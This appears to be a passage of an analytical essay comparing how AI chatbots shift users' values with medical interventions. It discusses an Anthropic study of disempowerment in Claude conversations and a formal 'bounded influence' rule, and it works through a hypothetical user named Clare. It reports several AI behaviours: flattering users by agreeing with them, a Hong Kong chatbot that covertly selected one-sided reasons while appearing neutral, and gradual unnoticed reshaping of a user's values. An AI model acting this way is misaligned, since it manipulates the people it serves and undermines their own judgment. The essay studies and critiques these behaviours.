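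Researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this the potential for disempowerment and compare it to medicine. A doctor controls both a patient's treatment and her understanding of it, so he could disempower her, even if he never does.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgments. The figure was 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong and accepted the chatbot's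 judgment that her partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic".

Sharma and colleagues distinguished actual distortion of a user's values from ordinary moral learning. They counted a distortion only if the user took on a moral view from the chatbot and later, in the same conversation, regretted or disowned it because the chatbot had influenced her. They counted it as learning if she had thought the view over and it felt like her own, which is more likely when a user says "I've decided" than when she says "you convinced me".

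Using this rule, the researchers found no distorted values in the week's conversations. In a second set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, some evidently met the rule, since the paper reports that users rated those conversations below average.

The rule can detect a change that a user rejects, but if a chatbot altered someone's values so thoroughly that she was glad of it, she would count as having learned. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice such a change, and warn against reading much into the absence of cases. So nobody knows how many people's values chatbots have changed, and the figure of 1 in 2,100 is only the share of conversations in which it could have happened.

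### Does it matter that a chatbot works through words?

The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel distinguish indirect influences, which work through a person's reasoning, from direct ones, which bypass it. They think the law should generally protect people more strongly against direct interventions. Their distinction gives a reason to worry less about chatbots than about electrodes, because a person can examine a chatbot's argument, answer it or walk away from it, while a drug or an electric current changes the mental processes she would use to evaluate its effects.

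In *Neuroethics* (2007), Neil Levy defends a parity principle, according to which the way an influence reaches a person's mind doesn't matter in itself. Much of our thinking depends on things outside the head, such as notebooks and other people, so someone can alter a person's mind by altering her surroundings. If changing her brain is wrong because it deceives her or weakens her control, changing her surroundings is wrong to the extent that it does the same.

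The trial of paroxetine and cognitive therapy gives Levy some support, because talking to a therapist, like taking the drug, made patients more outgoing. Bublitz and Merkel can answer that those patients knew what the therapist was trying to do and took part in it.

A persuasive chatbot is an indirect influence, since it uses language. The Hong Kong chatbot gave good reasons, because anyone judging the manager should consider the pressure he was under. But it selected reasons for one side while appearing neutral. Jurors can allow for a defence lawyer's one-sidedness because they know whom he represents. The participants could examine each point the chatbot made, but they didn't know they needed to correct for the points it left out.

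So they lacked some of the control that makes indirect influence more acceptable than a drug. Levy's approach handles this case better because it addresses control directly. Under that approach, the chatbot isn't as bad as a secret drug, since participants could disagree with it and most ratings moved only a little.

In the conversations with Claude, users' beliefs were most often at risk because Claude flattered them by agreeing with them. Users who wanted moral verdicts asked for them openly and seldom argued with the answers, so they made little use of their own reasoning even though nothing bypassed it. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, as when a child defers to her parents. Deferring is riskier when the adviser has heard only one side of a quarrel.

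### Do the reasons for clinical safeguards still hold?

Clare, a hypothetical 29-year-old nurse, talks to a chatbot most evenings about her boyfriend, who forgets their plans and sulks. In spring, she thinks loyalty matters most in a relationship. By autumn, she thinks people should leave once a relationship stops making them happy, and she has left him. She is glad she did, but her sister thinks the chatbot talked her into it.

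Researchers have applied some medical ideas to cases like Clare's. Sharma and colleagues call for informed consent and regular check-ins with users, and others have proposed limits on how far a system may change someone. This report extrapolates from the medical cases when it draws comparisons with tribunals, records made before surgery and switching off a stimulator, and nobody seems to have tested these ideas on chatbot users.

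Clare, like Elena, should be able to refuse a risk to her own mind. But Elena consents to one operation for one purpose, while Clare would have to consent to influence on any subject she might bring up. A warning when she opened her account would probably do little. Many DBS patients forget what they were told before surgery, and Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

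Sharma and colleagues suggest comparing the values that different models express, so that people can choose between them. The chatbot might help Clare more if it first asked whether she wanted its opinion of her boyfriend or help working out her own. A hidden push like the one in Hong Kong would still be unacceptable in a commercial product, because users can't consent to something the company conceals.

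A record of what someone valued beforehand is useful because the change may affect how they remember their old values. Clare has an advantage over Joan because her messages from the spring still exist word for word. Sharma and colleagues think a chatbot that remembered a user's values might be less likely to distort them. But the chatbot could also use those values to persuade the user. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it was addressing. Clare would be safer writing down her own views and keeping them somewhere the company can't read them.

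Elena's case goes to an independent reviewer partly because her surgeon may have a financial interest in it. A chatbot company certainly has a financial interest, but no tribunal could review millions of conversations. Outsiders could instead test the model before its release and after each update. The study by Sharma and colleagues is not an outside check, because it is a company's study of its own product. But they published the instructions they gave their classifiers so that others can compare different companies' chatbots, which makes outside checks easier.

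Switching off a stimulator and asking the patient again works because most effects of the current fade within hours. Arguments don't wear off like that. If Clare avoided the chatbot for a month, she would still remember what it had told her, and her friends' chatbots might have shaped the advice they gave her. If she went back to her old view, that would suggest the new one had depended on nightly reassurance. If she kept the new view, she couldn't tell from the test whether she had found good reasons for it or the chatbot's influence had simply lasted.

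The lesson about distrusting later approval applies best to AI systems, because Clare, like the patients, is judging the change by her new values. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes a similar point about markets, arguing that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

A company shouldn't take users' approval of an AI system as proof that it benefits them, just as a psychiatrist shouldn't rely on a patient's thanks. Users of Claude gave approving ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which a user had come to believe something false. However, these ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

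Gradual change protects a patient only if someone is watching, as the doctors in Ghent were. Clare's views changed a little each week, which may be why neither she nor her sister noticed until autumn. Sharma and colleagues compare this with how people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. Without monitoring, a slow change may be more dangerous than a sudden one, so limiting the pace of change also requires measuring it.

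### The "bounded influence" proposal

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule that would combine the two. They think AI systems inevitably affect what their users want, so designers should limit this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their rule compares the preferences a person can be expected to have with the system to those she would have under some baseline, such as no system at all. The distance between the two at step t is the gap, written Δ(t). The rule sets two caps:

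- the gap at each step: Δ(t) ≤ δ
- the sum of the gaps over the whole period: Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose we could measure how much Clare values loyalty on a scale from 0 to 100, and that δ is 5 and B is 15. The baseline is a chatbot that helps her set out her own reasons and gives no verdicts.

| Week | Loyalty at baseline | Loyalty with verdicts | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
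| 1 | 70 | 68 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 69 | 64 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 68 | 63 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 68 | 64 | 4 | 16 |

No weekly gap exceeds 5, but the total passes the cap of 15 in the fourth week. The rule therefore forbids the chatbot from behaving this way, even though Clare was moving back towards the baseline that week. The total adds the whole gap again each week, so an old change keeps counting towards the cap. Even a lasting difference of one point would break the cap in the sixteenth week.

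Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on each step as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far Clare can be from the baseline. She could go from 5 points below it to 5 points above it in a single week without breaking the cap. A limit on speed would cap how much her distance from the baseline, above or below, changes from one week to the next.

The rule can also miss influence that averages out, because it compares expected preferences. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed in a random direction when someone's rating was exactly 5. If its upward and downward pushes were equally strong, the expected change for that person would be zero, even though the chatbot was certain to push her one way or the other.

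Better formulas could fix these problems, but a formula based only on distance can't distinguish good change from bad. Suppose Clare's boyfriend hits her, and she believes loyalty requires her to stay. A chatbot that changed her mind in one evening would exceed both caps and might save her life. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate when their existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. A rule that kept a patient's craving close to its original level would prevent naltrexone from helping.

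Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it might be a human tutor. Clare's baseline could be no chatbot, a cautious chatbot or her friends. Her friends might have told her to leave in the first week, and compared with them, the cautious chatbot would be the one with undue influence. No one can observe what Clare would have thought under the chosen baseline. A company could give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the averages, but it still wouldn't know how the chatbot had affected Clare.

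Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Ruth's psilocybin would have failed this test when conversion was likely, because by her present standards it did more harm than good. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so a system following the rule would often do nothing.

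They would add other tests to the caps. One is whether the person endorses how things went, judged by her preferences at the end. Used alone, this test would reward a system for changing those preferences, so it needs a limit that doesn't depend on her approval. Another test is whether the system avoids increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This second test might help Clare most. If the chatbot relied on her account alone to tell her that her boyfriend was a narcissist, someone could object to that without deciding how much she ought to value loyalty.

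### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Elena has a diagnosis, so she and her doctors can agree in advance that success means fewer hours of checking. Clare isn't ill and didn't ask for new values, so a company can't usually claim that its chatbot restored a self hidden by illness, which is often the best defence of a treatment that changes someone. Clare also has decision-making capacity, so nobody may overrule her for her own good. The medical comparison fits users in crisis better. About one Claude conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and potential for disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues say that in an acute crisis the user's immediate safety should come before empowerment.

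Elena's surgeon also owes her a duty of care. He must follow her up, and he answers to a professional body if he neglects her. Sharma and colleagues note that medicine addresses doctors' power over patients by training doctors in ethics and requiring them to respect patients' autonomy and interests. Clare has no such relationship with the company that runs her chatbot. Even the study of Claude looked at conversations one at a time, so it couldn't have followed her from spring to autumn. Most clinical safeguards assume that a particular person is responsible for carrying them out, and without one they may exist only as written terms and conditions.

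A doctor changes one patient at a time, whereas a chatbot can influence millions of people in the same direction. If 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgments, 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 of them. Small shifts also matter more at that scale. Half a point of extra leniency towards nepotism hardly affects Clare's life, but the same shift across a country could change what employers get away with. Individual consent wouldn't prevent this, because each user might agree to her own small shift. Teng and colleagues worry that people's views may also become more alike.

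An AI company with millions of users could measure rare harms that small DBS studies miss, if it looked for them.

Makers of brain stimulators want to earn money too, but a neurologist chooses the patient's settings. A chatbot company decides how its own product behaves, and it gains when people keep using it. The approval ratings suggest that users like having a chatbot take over their judgment, so companies may be tempted to build chatbots that do this.

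The evidence that training does this is limited. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. When they used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among Claude's replies, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The commercial motive is a good reason for outside testing, but nobody has shown that it caused the patterns in the Claude conversations.

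### Does ordinary influence need a medical model?

Friends, teachers, novels and sermons change people's values without consent forms or waiting periods. Clare's sister might have persuaded her over dinner to leave, and nobody would have wanted a tribunal to approve that conversation. If the chatbot gave Clare a good reason she hadn't thought of, it would be insulting to make her spend a month away from the chatbot before acting on it. Medical safeguards suit interventions that are physically risky and that patients can't inspect for themselves. They don't suit an honest argument, because it poses no physical risk and the person hearing it can examine it.

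This objection is right about most uses of a chatbot. Kanwal and Tran likewise regard influence on preferences as natural, and say that requirements should grow with a system's influence on people. Someone who occasionally asks for help with a wedding speech needs very little protection.

But we do hold ordinary influence to some standards. We expect a salesman to admit that he is selling something, and we think less of a friend who pretends to be neutral while trying to break up a couple. Clare's sister can be wrong too, but Clare knows her sister's motives and history, and her sister has met the boyfriend. A chatbot that Clare consults every night has more influence on her than most friends do. It gets only her account, and she can't see its aims, so she has fewer ways to check what it tells her.

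Full medical safeguards make the most sense for systems that people use as therapy, or that companies build to change what users value. For Clare, outside testing of the model and honesty about aims would remove much of the danger. It would also help if, before calling her boyfriend selfish, the chatbot reminded her that it had heard only her side.
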